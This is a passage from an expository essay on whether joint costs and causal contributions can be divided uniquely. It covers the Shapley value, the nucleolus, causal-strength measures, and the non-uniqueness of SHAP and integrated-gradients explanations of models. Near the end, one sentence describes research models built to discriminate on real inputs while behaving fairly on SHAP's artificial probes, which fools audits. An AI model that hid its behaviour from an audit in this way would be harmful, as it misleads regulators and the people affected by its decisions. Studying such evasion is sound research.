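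The **nucleolus** makes the smallest gain any group gets from cooperating as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. A group's gain is c(S) minus the sum of its members' bills. Here the tightest limits are on flood control alone and on navigation and power together. These limits keep flood control's bill between 136,179 and 140,826. The nucleolus sets it at the midpoint, so flood control gains 2,323.5, and navigation and power together gain the same amount.

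| | Navigation | Flood control | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 151,968 | 134,895 | 228,137 |
| Separable costs remaining benefits | 152,571 | 137,624 | 224,805 |
| Nucleolus | 155,367 | 138,503 | 221,130 |
| Lowest bill in the core | 147,630 | 136,179 | 213,393 |
| Highest bill in the core | 163,520 | 140,826 | 231,191 |

Under the Shapley value, navigation and power together pay 380,105, although a project serving only those two would cost 378,821. The Shapley value therefore lies outside the core. Flood control pays 1,284 less than it adds to the cost, and navigation and power cover the difference.

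The primitive functions show why. Combining flood control with navigation saves 2,739, and combining it with power saves 23,552, but combining all three adds an extra cost of 21,644 that no pair incurs. When flood control joins last, it brings both savings and all of the extra cost. The Shapley value credits it with half of each saving but charges it only a third of the extra cost.

On the Authority's actual figures, the more purposes the works already serve, the less another one adds to the cost. Shapley proved that his value is always in the core when costs follow this pattern. Power's share would be about 194,000, 196,000 or 202,800 under the three methods, with the Shapley value now giving the lowest figure instead of the highest. But the core would allow anything from 110,977 to 250,096, so agreement among well-known formulas is a poor measure of how much a share could vary.

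A. I. Sobolev proved in 1975 that the nucleolus is the only efficient and symmetric method that is both covariant and consistent. Covariance means that changing the currency converts every bill at the same rate, and that adding a cost that belongs to one party alone raises only that party's bill, by the amount added. A method is consistent if no subgroup would change its bills by applying the same method to what it owes together. For example, suppose everybody accepts flood control's bill of 138,502.5, which leaves 376,497.5 for navigation and power to divide. If either of them can cooperate with flood control at that price, navigation's bill could reasonably lie anywhere between 147,630 and 163,104.5. The nucleolus charges navigation the midpoint, 155,367.25, in both this smaller division and the original one.

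So at least two different divisions are each the only one that satisfies its own set of fairness axioms. With only two parties, the Shapley value, the nucleolus and the engineers' method all split the gain from cooperation in half, so the conflict doesn't appear.

Sometimes the core is empty. Suppose serving one party costs 6, serving any two costs 7 and serving all three costs 11. In a core division, no pair would pay more than 7 between them. Adding up the limits for the three pairs gives 21 and counts each party's bill twice, so the three bills could total at most 10.5, which is less than the 11 needed.

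### When a higher cost lowers a bill

Requiring consistency and a division in the core can mean that one participant pays less when the total cost rises. If the dam system costs another 3,000, the engineers' method charges navigation about 1,200 more and flood control nearly 2,000 more, but power pays 169 less. In another of Young's examples, a water system for 18 municipalities in southern Sweden, combined into six groups, the nucleolus lowers one group's bill by 0.49 million crowns when the total cost rises by 4 million.

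Young proved that this is not a defect that a cleverer formula could remove. A method is monotonic if a rise in the cost of one group, with all other costs unchanged, never lowers the bill of anyone in that group. With five or more parties, no method that always chooses from the core, when there is one, can be monotonic. The proof is an example:

| Group | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|
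| Parties 3 and 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Parties 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Parties 1, 3 and 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Parties 2, 4 and 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Parties 1, 2, 4 and 5 | 9 | 12 |
| All five | 11 | 12 |

Suppose every group not listed costs 12 in both cases, which is too much to affect the result. Each party belongs to exactly three of the first five groups. Before the change, the limits for these groups add up to 33, so the bills can total at most 11. They have to total 11, so each of these groups must pay exactly its limit. The only bills that do this are 0, 1, 2, 7 and 1 for parties 1 to 5. After the change, the same reasoning leaves only 3, 0, 0, 6 and 3. Parties 2 and 4 belong to both of the groups whose costs rose, yet each pays 1 less.

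*Core and monotonic allocation methods* (1998) extended the result to four parties and showed that with three, infinitely many monotonic methods stay in the core. With four or more, people have to choose which principle to give up. Young recommends the Shapley value when an organisation divides its costs in parts or revises them regularly, and the nucleolus for a single investment that some of the parties might abandon. These reasons are sensible, but they concern the purpose of the division, and Young concludes that no method suits every purpose.

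### Choosing the parties and the worth function

All of these theorems assume that the worth function has already been constructed. Shubik (1984) conceded in *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs* that the original proposal had not stressed enough how much depends on that construction.

One standard method sets a group's worth at the payoff it can guarantee itself when everyone else tries to limit that payoff. Shubik describes a game in which each of two players can guarantee 0 alone and the pair can earn 10. The Shapley value gives them 5 each. But player 1 can hold player 2 to 0 only by losing 1,000, whereas player 2 can take 10 and player 1 can then do no better than 0. The method assigns both players the same worth because it leaves out what a player loses by carrying out a threat. John Harsanyi had proposed a different calculation that includes this loss.

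A group's earnings may also depend on how those outside it organise themselves. Shubik suggests calculating one worth function from the best case for each group and another from the worst case. The axioms don't determine which to use.

Nor do they determine what counts as a party. In an example of Young's, a mathematician travels from Washington to give three lectures in Boston, two in New York and one in Chicago, for a total fare of $540. Separate trips would cost $180, $120 and $420. A trip to New York and Boston would cost $180, one to New York and Chicago $480, and one to Boston and Chicago $510. The Shapley value depends on whether the parties are the three sponsors or the six lectures:

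| Parties | New York | Boston | Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sponsors | $60 | $105 | $375 |
| Six lectures | $52 | $123 | $365 |

Both rows satisfy all four axioms and use the same fares.

The accounting researcher Rajiv Banker objected to this dependence in 1981. *Fairness in Cost Allocations*, a chapter by Sachin Banker, Rajiv Banker and colleagues in *Advances in Accounting Behavioral Research* (ed. Karim, 2024), sets out the alternative, which replaces Shapley's additivity with the condition that splitting one cost centre into two must not change the combined bill if total use stays the same. Suppose two divisions share a facility that costs 60 however much they use it. The Shapley value charges them 30 each. If one division splits in two, all three pay 20, and the other original division saves 10 without changing anything. Under Banker's axioms, divisions are instead billed in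 proportion to their use, so the split would not affect what the other division pays.

### Which divisions do people accept?

Experiments give some idea of how the axioms would fare under Young's test of voluntary acceptance.

de Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, asked people with nothing to gain to divide money among three others. One version concerned musicians who could earn $900 as a trio. As pairs, musicians 1 and 2 could earn $800, 1 and 3 could earn $600, and 2 and 3 could earn $400, while nobody could perform alone. An equal split gives each of them $300, and the Shapley value gives them $400, $300 and $200.

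On average, people chose a compromise between the Shapley value and an equal split. When the recipients had earned the amounts through a quiz, the Shapley value had a weight of about 37% and the equal split had the rest. Assigning the amounts at random made little difference, but in the story about musicians the weight on the Shapley value was about one and a half times as large. Average choices fitted symmetry and additivity but clearly violated the dummy axiom, because people gave money even to a recipient who added nothing.

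In these problems, nobody could earn anything alone. In *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, d'Eon and Larson (2020) varied what each person could earn alone and found that this strongly influenced how participants divided the money. In one problem, A and B could each earn 2 alone and C could earn nothing. A and B together could earn 38, A and C 40, B and C 10, and all three 60. The Shapley value is 30 for A and 15 each for B and C. Participants who did not split the money equally tended to treat A and B alike and give C less. In four of the six problems of this type, none of the 74 participants chose the Shapley value. Across the experiments, participants' divisions violated additivity as well as the dummy axiom.

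Banker and colleagues tested two-party agreements in which participants who had contributed different amounts had to agree on how to divide a cost saving or lose it. Offers that divided the saving in proportion to contributions won more acceptance than equal divisions, which the Shapley value prescribes for two parties. The chapter also describes two American court cases. One court split a fee equally between two lawyers because no official evidence distinguished their contributions, while another divided the cost of cleaning up a landfill by factors such as the volume and toxicity of each company's waste.

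These experiments are evidence against the claim that the four axioms express what everybody already regards as fair. They can't show that an axiom is wrong, since people may be inconsistent or may not have thought a problem through.

### Does agreement make a share checkable?

Callen offered accountants three axioms, adapted from Jan Mossin's work on company mergers. If a project does not interact with the rest of the firm, its depreciation charge depends only on its own costs and revenues. If two projects do not interact with each other, their joint charge is the sum of their separate charges. Projects with the same costs and revenues get the same charges. According to Callen, only the Shapley value satisfies all three axioms.

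In Callen's example of two interacting projects, the method sets first-year depreciation at about $175 for A and $52 for B, halfway between the results of counting each project first. The rates of return are then 14.3% for A and 16.3% for B. Alone, A would earn 10% and B 8%. The method reverses the ranking because each project gets half of the extra cash, but B costs half as much as A.

Callen begins with Thomas's definition of "incorrigible", but later counts a method as corrigible if it is the only one that satisfies reasonable criteria, which is a different property. A mathematician could prove that a method has this property without knowing anything about a real project, so the proof does not make A's charge of $175 any easier to check against the facts.

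With agreed axioms, readers could still catch an accountant who misapplied them. Biddle and Steinberg are also right that a choice among methods need not be arbitrary just because no method suits every purpose. The division would then be reasoned and conventional, in the senses distinguished earlier, but still uncheckable.

Callen concedes that without a "uniquely justifiable" method, "Thomas is probably correct". The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies its axioms, but by Sobolev's theorem the nucleolus is the only one that satisfies a different set. An auditor of the dam system would have to reject a bill of 221,130 for power if the rules prescribed the Shapley value, and a bill of 228,137 if they prescribed the nucleolus, although nothing about the dams would have changed.

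## Which facts about interacting causes need no convention?

In 1974, the geneticist Richard Lewontin made a similar argument about nature and nurture. His article, reprinted as *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006), compares two building jobs. If two men lay bricks for a wall, counting each man's bricks fairly measures his contribution. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin held that nobody can divide a single outcome into amounts due to each cause unless the causes are completely independent. It therefore makes no sense to say that a man owes so many inches of his height to his genes and the rest to his environment.

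Lewontin thought that some facts about interacting causes could be measured. He wanted geneticists to study the norm of reaction, a table that gives the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. This is much like a worth function, except that each factor can have more settings than "present" and "absent".

### Why dividing the variation doesn't help

Geneticists often divide the variation in height across a population rather than the height of one person. The standard technique, analysis of variance, measures how far the averages for each genotype and each environment lie from the overall average. Any systematic variation that these averages don't explain counts as interaction.

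Lewontin objected that the result depends on which genotypes and environments happen to be common. A small table of crop yields from *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (Northcott, 2006) can illustrate this:

| | Old greenhouse | New greenhouse |
|---|---|---|
| Old plant strain | 4 | 6 |
| New plant strain | 8 | 2 |

If all four combinations are equally common, both strains average 5, so strain accounts for none of the variance, the greenhouse for 20% and the interaction for 80%. If the strains are still equally common but nine in ten plants of each strain grow in old greenhouses, strain accounts for about 59% of the variance, the greenhouse for 8% and the interaction for 33%, even though the yields in the table haven't changed.

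These percentages also can't be used to predict what would happen if one source of variation disappeared. If every farmer in the first population switched to the new strain, strain would no longer vary, but the variance would rise from 5 to 9 because the new strain is more sensitive to the greenhouse. Lewontin recommended that geneticists stop estimating such quantities, much as Thomas wanted accountants to stop allocating.

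Lewontin made one exception, for cases where the difference between any two genotypes is the same in every environment. But he warned against assuming that such cases are common. In data on the survival of fruit fly larvae at three temperatures, most genotypes did better at some temperatures than others, and their rankings often changed with temperature.

### Comparing a cause with a stated alternative

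In 1988 the philosopher Elliott Sober asked when it is possible to apportion responsibility among causes. It seems easy when gravity and electricity both accelerate a particle, because each force adds its own amount of acceleration. It is much harder for a corn plant, which needs both genes and an environment to grow at all. Sober concluded that science has no single way of apportioning causal responsibility, and that different sciences understand the problem differently.

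Northcott replied that one definition covers both cases. The strength of a cause is the outcome with the cause minus the outcome with a stated alternative, under the same background conditions. This is a removal effect. In Northcott's example, a corn plant of an expensive strain, treated with the best of three fertilisers, grows to 145 cm. The strength of each cause depends on the comparison:

| Compared with | Genes | Environment |
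|---|---|---|
| No genes, or an environment where nothing grows | 145 cm | 145 cm |
| The average of the other two strains or fertilisers | 7.5 cm | 45 cm |

The figures in the first row add up to twice the plant's height, but this is no contradiction, because removing both causes together also reduces its height by 145 cm.

Northcott's definition shows that Lewontin's claim was too strong, since people can assign meaningful quantities to interacting causes of a single outcome. But none of these figures divides the 145 cm between genes and environment, and Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, accepts that there is "no single canonical apportionment". The definition still helps with decisions. Suppose a farmer has the old strain and the old greenhouse, and can afford to replace only one. A new strain would add 4 to the yield and a new greenhouse only 2. Analysis of variance,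 with all four combinations equally common, ranks the greenhouse higher because it includes the poor yield from replacing both, which this farmer cannot do.

Sprenger (2017), in *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength*, argues from axioms for a similar measure, the difference that intervening on a cause makes to the probability of its effect. The axioms support a quantity that experiments can measure, not a way to divide a total among causes.

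Other philosophers have proposed different measures. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, give the example of a forest fire started by lightning. Oxygen made the bigger difference, because there could have been no fire without it, whereas a careless smoker might have started one without the lightning. But lightning came closer to being sufficient, since forests always contain oxygen and seldom burn. Baron and colleagues argue that people should cite such facts directly, because calling one factor "more of a cause" adds nothing.

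Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, reply that degrees of causation can be useful even if there is no unique way to measure them. For example, researchers have measured how meals and exercise change the probability, timing and severity of low blood sugar, and someone with diabetes can act on any of these without deciding which is the true measure. Illari and colleagues also cite experiments in which people gave higher causal ratings to events that had raised the probability of the outcome more. This is good evidence that people think about causes in degrees, but neither side of the debate claims that a single correct measure exists.

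### What the table of outcomes settles

In the earlier example, the outcome is 0 with neither factor, 20 with A alone, 10 with B alone and 60 with both. Once an analyst has fixed these four numbers, several facts follow whichever rule of division anyone prefers:

| Fact | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Removing A from the pair lowers the outcome by 50 | 60 − 10 |
| Removing B from the pair lowers it by 40 | 60 − 20 |
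| Removing both lowers it by 60 | 60 − 0 |
| The interaction is 30 | 60 − 20 − 10 + 0 |
| Any share based on orders is between 20 and 50 for A | A's smallest and largest marginal contributions |
| Any share based on orders is between 10 and 40 for B | B's smallest and largest marginal contributions |

The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure effects. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide to reporting medical research, points out that researchers can measure effects as differences or as ratios. Suppose a model gives a certain answer 5% of the time with neither factor A nor factor B, 10% with A alone, 20% with B alone and 40% with both. On the difference scale, the interaction is 40 − 20 − 10 + 5 = 15 percentage points. On the ratio scale, there is no interaction, because A doubles the probability, B quadruples it, and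 both together multiply it by eight. Anyone who reports an interaction should therefore state the scale.

The table can also show that a factor never matters. Suppose a third factor, C, changes nothing when added to any subset of the others. C's marginal contributions are then all 0, so every rule that averages them gives C a share of 0. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) proves that adding such a factor leaves the other factors' Shapley values unchanged. But an equal split among all three would cut A's and B's shares from 30 each to 20.

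A single test cannot establish that a factor never matters. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie about a drug that activates proteins and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so testing each separately would show no effect, even though the treatment works.

The bounds on shares hold because an average always falls within the range of the numbers averaged. A rule that ignores the orders can break these bounds, for instance by giving A the whole 60.

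With two factors, the width of each range equals the size of the interaction, so if there is no interaction, each range is a single number. The same is true for any number of additive factors, because a factor adds the same amount whichever subset it joins, so all order-based rules agree. The two bricklayers are an example. An equal split could still give a different answer, but only by ignoring how much each bricklayer adds.

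### When a ranking is stable

Sometimes people need only a ranking. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) notes that numbers for responsibility can rank events by causal relevance even if the numbers have no meaning on their own.

Suppose a rule credits each factor with p times its effect alone plus q times its effect when added to the other factor, with the same weights for A and B. A then gets 20p + 50q and B gets 10p + 40q. The difference is 10(p + q), so A ranks higher as long as neither weight is negative and at least one is positive. This covers trying each factor alone (p = 1, q = 0), removing each in turn (p = 0, q = 1) and the Shapley value (p = q = ½). Of these three, only the Shapley value gives credits that add up to 60.

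With more factors, let p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on be the weights for contributions to subsets of size 0, 1, 2 and so on. A's lead over B is then:

Some rankings of causes don't depend on how credit is weighted. Shapley values, Banzhaf values and other semivalues credit a cause with a weighted average of what it adds to each subset S of the other causes. The weight pₛ is never negative and depends only on s, the size of S. If v(S) is the outcome when only the causes in S are present, then A's credit minus B's credit is Σ (pₛ + pₛ₊₁) × [v(S ∪ {A}) − v(S ∪ {B})], summed over every subset S that contains neither A nor B. So if adding A to each of these subsets gives at least as high an outcome as adding B, every semivalue gives A at least as much credit as B.

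If A produces more than B alongside every such subset, A ranks above B under every rule of this kind. The Banzhaf index, which gives all subsets equal weight, is one such rule. *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering* (2019), on crediting database entries for the answer to a query, says that the case for choosing the Shapley value or the Banzhaf index over the other is "yet to be established". Someone who needs only the ranking doesn't have to choose between them when A produces more in every comparison.

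If the comparisons conflict, the ranking depends on how they are weighted. Suppose A alone produces 20 and B alone produces 10, but with a third factor, C, A produces 30 and B produces 50. Testing A and B separately, without C, puts A ahead by 10. Removing each from the full set of three puts B ahead by 20. The Shapley value gives these two comparisons equal weight, which puts B ahead by 5.

Baron and colleagues use the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining voters' preferences to argue that no acceptable method can always combine conflicting rankings of causes into one. The theorem covers only methods that use nothing but the rankings, so it does not rule out the Shapley value, which averages marginal contributions that are all in the same units. But somebody still has to choose the weights for that average, and in the example with C, this choice determines which factor ranks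 first.

A fixed order gives A and B different weights, so B leads in the original example if A always comes first. If a rule averages the two orders, A leads only when the order starting with B has a weight above one third. If the interaction were smaller than 10, the difference between what A and B produce alone, the ranking would be the same under every order.

The direction of causation can be a good reason to credit causes in a fixed order. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) describes a method that does this, crediting each cause with the effect of changing it after the causes that precede it but before those that follow it. An experiment can confirm that A influences B, but it cannot show that A should receive credit first.

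### Does "removed" need a convention too?

A critic could object that removal effects are just as conventional as shares, because somebody has to decide what removal means. Northcott agrees that "absence" is only shorthand for some alternative event, such as leaving the fertiliser in its container.

The analyst also has to say what else would be different if the cause were absent. In an example of Sober's, Sherlock Holmes shoots Moriarty dead, but Watson would have done so if Holmes had not. Holmes's shot made all the difference compared with a situation in which nobody fires, but none compared with one in which Watson fires instead.

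However, choosing different comparisons doesn't lead to conflicting claims. One analyst might report that replacing a word with a blank lowers a model's score by 50, and another that replacing it with a synonym lowers the score by 5. Both can be right, because they have described different experiments. But if the synonym actually lowers the score by 30, the second analyst is wrong. People choose the comparison to suit their purpose, as the farmer does when she compares only the improvements she can afford, but the result doesn't depend on any agreement between them.

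Stating every assumption does not make a share testable in the same way. Of the two analysts, one credited A with 35 of the 60 and the other credited it with 30. If they also agree on the replacements, the background conditions and the scale, they predict the same result for every experiment on A and B, so no experiment can test one share against the other.

The claim "A's Shapley value is 35" can be checked, because new measurements could show that the outcomes behind it are wrong. But "A's equal share is 30" would pass the same check, so the analyst who says 35 cannot use it to settle the question Thomas called incorrigible.

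The share also leaves out information that the outcomes contain. When the total is 60, A's Shapley value is ½ × (60 + v({A}) − v({B})), so it is 35 whenever A alone produces 10 more than B alone. If A alone produces 35 and B alone 25, removing A from the pair lowers the total by 35. But removing A lowers it by 60 if A alone produces 10 and B alone produces nothing. A reader who knows only the total and A's share cannot tell which case holds, and so cannot predict the effect of removing A.

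## Do the axioms fix how much each input feature counts?

The fairness axioms apply only once somebody has constructed a table of outcomes, so they can't guide that first step in crediting a model's input features.

### How SHAP divides a prediction

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations". It works in four steps:

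1. Choose the output to explain, such as the probability that a loan applicant will default.
2. Subtract the model's average output over a set of reference cases. If the average is 10% and this applicant's figure is 30%, the total to divide is 20 percentage points.
3. For every subset S of the features, estimate what the model would output on average if the analyst knew only the features in S. This estimate is v(S).
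4. Apply the Shapley formula to the resulting table.

Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as a conditional expectation, the average output over cases that match the applicant on every feature in S. Because such averages are hard to calculate, Lundberg and Lee approximated them by assuming the features are independent. Under that assumption, the analyst keeps the applicant's values for the features in S and takes the other values from the reference cases, even if the combination makes no sense.

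According to the paper's main theorem, only one additive method meets three conditions: the shares and the average add up to the prediction, an absent feature gets nothing, and the shares obey strong monotonicity, the condition from Young's theorem. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found a gap in this theorem, because a rule that always adds the features in the same order also meets all three. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) closes the gap by adding a symmetry condition.

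The theorem covers step 4, but it still doesn't cover step 3. Lundberg and Lee say the method is unique "for a given simplified input mapping", meaning a given way of turning "these features are present and those are absent" into an input the model can process. The 2025 proof also takes this mapping as given.

### Integrated gradients and the price of a good

Integrated gradients avoids switching features on and off. The analyst picks a baseline x′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line from it to the actual input x, brightening all the pixels together. At each point, the gradient shows how fast the output would change if one feature changed slightly. The credit for feature i is its total change multiplied by its average gradient along the line:

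IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) notes that this corresponds to an older cost-sharing method called Aumann-Shapley. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published it in 1974 as a value for games in which each player is vanishingly small. Suppose a factory makes several goods, f is its total cost and xᵢ is the quantity of good i. With a baseline of zero, the integral is a price per unit of good i. It equals the extra cost per unit of making slightly more of that good, averaged as the factory scales up all its goods in proportion. At these prices, customers together pay exactly the factory's total cost minus any cost it would have if it produced nothing.

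*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) applies the method to changes that don't start from zero. In its example, a manufacturer's spending on a foreign part is amount × price × exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the gradient at the final values gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5. Multiplying each change by the average gradient along the straight line from the initial to the final values gives about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which add up to 86.

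The Shapley value gives the same three figures here if an "absent" factor keeps its initial value. But Sun and Sundararajan proved that the two methods always agree only for a narrow class of functions, in which any product contains each variable at most once. A small change to the model takes it outside this class. Let f = x₁ × x₂², with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1):

- **Shapley value:** the output is 0 unless both features are 1, so the whole total of 1 is interaction, and each feature gets 1/2.
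- **Integrated gradients:** at the point (α, α), the gradient is α² for x₁ and 2α² for x₂. The averages are 1/3 and 2/3, and each feature changes by 1, so these are also the shares.

The Shapley value uses only the four combinations of 0 and 1, where x₂² equals x₂. Integrated gradients also uses the values in between, where x₂² and x₂ differ. But Sundararajan and Najmi explain that, for a smooth function, the Shapley value approaches integrated gradients if an analyst splits the change in each feature into many tiny steps and treats every step as a separate player.

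Both methods satisfy versions of the four Shapley axioms, as do infinitely many others once features can vary continuously. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore add further conditions. One is that changing a feature's units, say from Celsius to Fahrenheit, must not change its credit. They then get two uniqueness results:

- The baseline version of the Shapley value is the only method that also satisfies *demand monotonicity*: if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it never lowers that feature's credit.
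- Integrated gradients is the only method that also satisfies *proportionality*: if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, credit is proportional to their values.

For f = (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), the total is 216. Integrated gradients divides it into 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while the Shapley value gives 170 and 46. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) presents more sets of axioms that lead to integrated gradients. Each method is the only one that satisfies its own list of axioms, as with the Shapley value and the nucleolus.

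### One model and two worth functions

How an analyst fills in absent features can matter even more. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives the example of a model that returns x₁. A second feature, x₂, always equals x₁, and both are 0 or 1 with equal chance. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the total to divide between the two features is 0.5.

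| Features known | Average output, filling in from matching cases | Average output, filling in independently |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Share of x₁** | **0.25** | **0.5** |
| **Share of x₂** | **0.25** | **0** |

The columns differ only when x₂ alone is known. In every case where x₂ is 1, x₁ is also 1, so the average output is 1. If an analyst instead fills in x₁ independently of x₂, x₁ is 0 half the time, so the average output is 0.5.

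Both pairs of shares satisfy all four Shapley axioms. The first pair satisfies the dummy axiom even though it gives credit to x₂, which the model ignores. This is because the axiom concerns the worth function, and in the first column x₂ raises the outcome when it is added first.

Sundararajan and Najmi found several such variants in the literature. Some researchers retrain the model on every subset of the features, some average over matching cases, some draw each absent feature separately, and others use a single baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that these differences make "the uniqueness result meaningless". That is a little strong, because the theorem still gives exactly one answer for each table, but it doesn't determine whether x₂ should get 0.25 or 0.

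### Faithful to the model or to the data?

Janzing and colleagues argue for the independent method on causal grounds. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. Those numbers cause the output, and an analyst can change one without changing the others, even if the real characteristics are strongly correlated. In their example, changing the number entered for x₂ doesn't affect the output, so x₂ should get no credit.

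The argument for using matching cases is that a feature can carry information about others. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, mention redlining, where lenders used neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. A model that never receives an applicant's race can still treat racial groups differently, and a method that credits indirect influence can help reveal this. Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22" because both options have serious drawbacks.

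Matching cases are often scarce. If each of an applicant's values is unique in the data, only the applicant's own case matches any of them. Whichever feature comes first in the order therefore gets all the credit, and averaging over orders gives every feature the same share. Sundararajan and Najmi saw this with a model of diabetes progression trained on records of 442 patients. The model used only three of its ten features, but the other seven also received credit. After the researchers added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features received equal shares.

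Filling in features independently creates inputs that could never occur. Kumar and colleagues imagine a dataset in which the third feature is always the product of the first two. Varying the third feature separately tests the model on cases unlike any in its training data, where its output may mean little. They cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on real cases but behaved differently on the artificial ones that SHAP uses, so its explanations made the models look fair.

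Taking into account how the features affect each other in the real world gives further answers. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes calculating what would happen if somebody set the real features in S to their given values. In the copy example, if x₁ causes x₂, setting x₂ would not change x₁, so x₁ would get the full 0.5. If x₂ causes x₁, setting either one to 1 would make the output 1, so each would get 0.25.

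Another proposal, by Frye and colleagues, keeps the averages over matching cases but always adds causes before their effects, which gives up symmetry. If x₂ causes x₁, x₂ gets the whole 0.5, and x₁, the only feature the model uses, gets nothing.

### Baselines, outputs and duplicate features

When features don't interact, all order-based rules agree, but the shares can still depend on the baseline. Suppose a model adds two independent features, each either 1 or 2. The first is 2 in 90% of cases and the second in 50%. For the input (2, 2), each feature gets 1 if the baseline is (1, 1). If the baseline is the average, the first gets 0.1 and the second gets 0.5. Sundararajan and Najmi regard such unequal shares as a failure of symmetry, because the model treats both features alike. Janzing and colleagues reply that the value further from its average does more to explain an unusual output.

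*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists common baselines, including all zeros, the average case, a random training example and a blurred copy of an image. Sometimes there is a practical reason to choose a particular baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that an applicant refused a loan may want to know what she can change, such as her qualifications. A baseline with her age, which she can't change, gives age no credit.

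The result also depends on which output the analyst explains. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, compared explanations of the same model's probability, its log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that an event happens to the probability that it doesn't) and its final yes-or-no decision. The explanations could differ on which feature mattered most, and even on whether a feature had raised or lowered the output.

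Then the analyst has to decide what counts as one feature. Kumar and colleagues consider adding a column C to the data that always equals an existing column B. If the analyst fills in from matching cases, knowing C is as good as knowing B. With the earlier outcomes of 20 for A alone, 10 for B alone and 60 for both, the shares change as follows:

| Features counted | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 35 | 25 | – |
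| A, B and C | 40 | 10 | 10 |

A gains 5, although the model gives the same output in every case that can occur. A now joins after B or its duplicate in two-thirds of the orders instead of half, so it gets its larger contribution of 50 more often. Kumar and colleagues point out that if B is a sensitive characteristic and C is an innocuous one that matches it perfectly, two fairness audits of the same function could report different amounts of influence.

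With some methods, the credit each feature gets depends on how a program carries out its calculation. Deep SHAP, a faster version of SHAP for neural networks, applies the Shapley value layer by layer. Sundararajan and Najmi show that when a model multiplies x₁ by x₂ and then by x₃, with all three equal to 1 and a baseline of 0, Deep SHAP gives 1/2 to x₃ and 1/4 to each of the others. If the model multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, x₁ gets the 1/2. Applying the Shapley value to the whole function gives each feature 1/3.

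### Can further axioms restore uniqueness?

Some researchers have responded by proposing axioms for the worth function itself. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, require, among other things, that a change in the model's behaviour on very rare inputs has little effect on the worth function. They prove that only one worth function meets all their conditions:

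v(S) = f(z) × p(z)

Here z takes the actual values for the features in S and the baseline values for the rest, and p(z) measures how likely such an input is. They call this the joint baseline. To test it, they altered an income-prediction model's behaviour on unusual inputs. The credit given to the sex feature fell sharply under three established methods but hardly changed under the joint baseline.

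However, the shares now add up to f(x)p(x) − f(x′)p(x′) rather than to the change in the prediction, so they mix the output with how common the input is. The dummy condition is also weaker, since it covers only features that affect neither the output nor the probability. In the example of the copy, with a baseline of (0, 0), the mixed inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) never occur, so their worth is 0. The input (1, 1) has a worth of 1 × 0.5, so each feature gets 0.25, even though the model ignores x₂.

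Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, start from a different complaint. Their example is a small decision tree with two independent features, so it makes no difference whether the analyst fills in absent features from matching cases:

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and stays at 1 for any x₂ as long as x₁ = 1. Yet SHAP gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 0.25. The average output is 0.75 with nothing known, 1 with x₁ known and 1.25 with x₂ known. Adding x₁ first therefore raises the average by 0.25, while adding it after x₂ lowers the average by 0.25, and the two effects cancel out.

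Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but replace the worth function. In one version, v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the same output, and 0 otherwise. Then x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. They prove that, with this worth function, a feature scores 0 exactly when it belongs to no minimal set of features that guarantees the output. A simpler variant, which is easy to add to existing SHAP software, lacks this guarantee. In a small test on 112 inputs to six decision trees, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 cases, and the variant never did.

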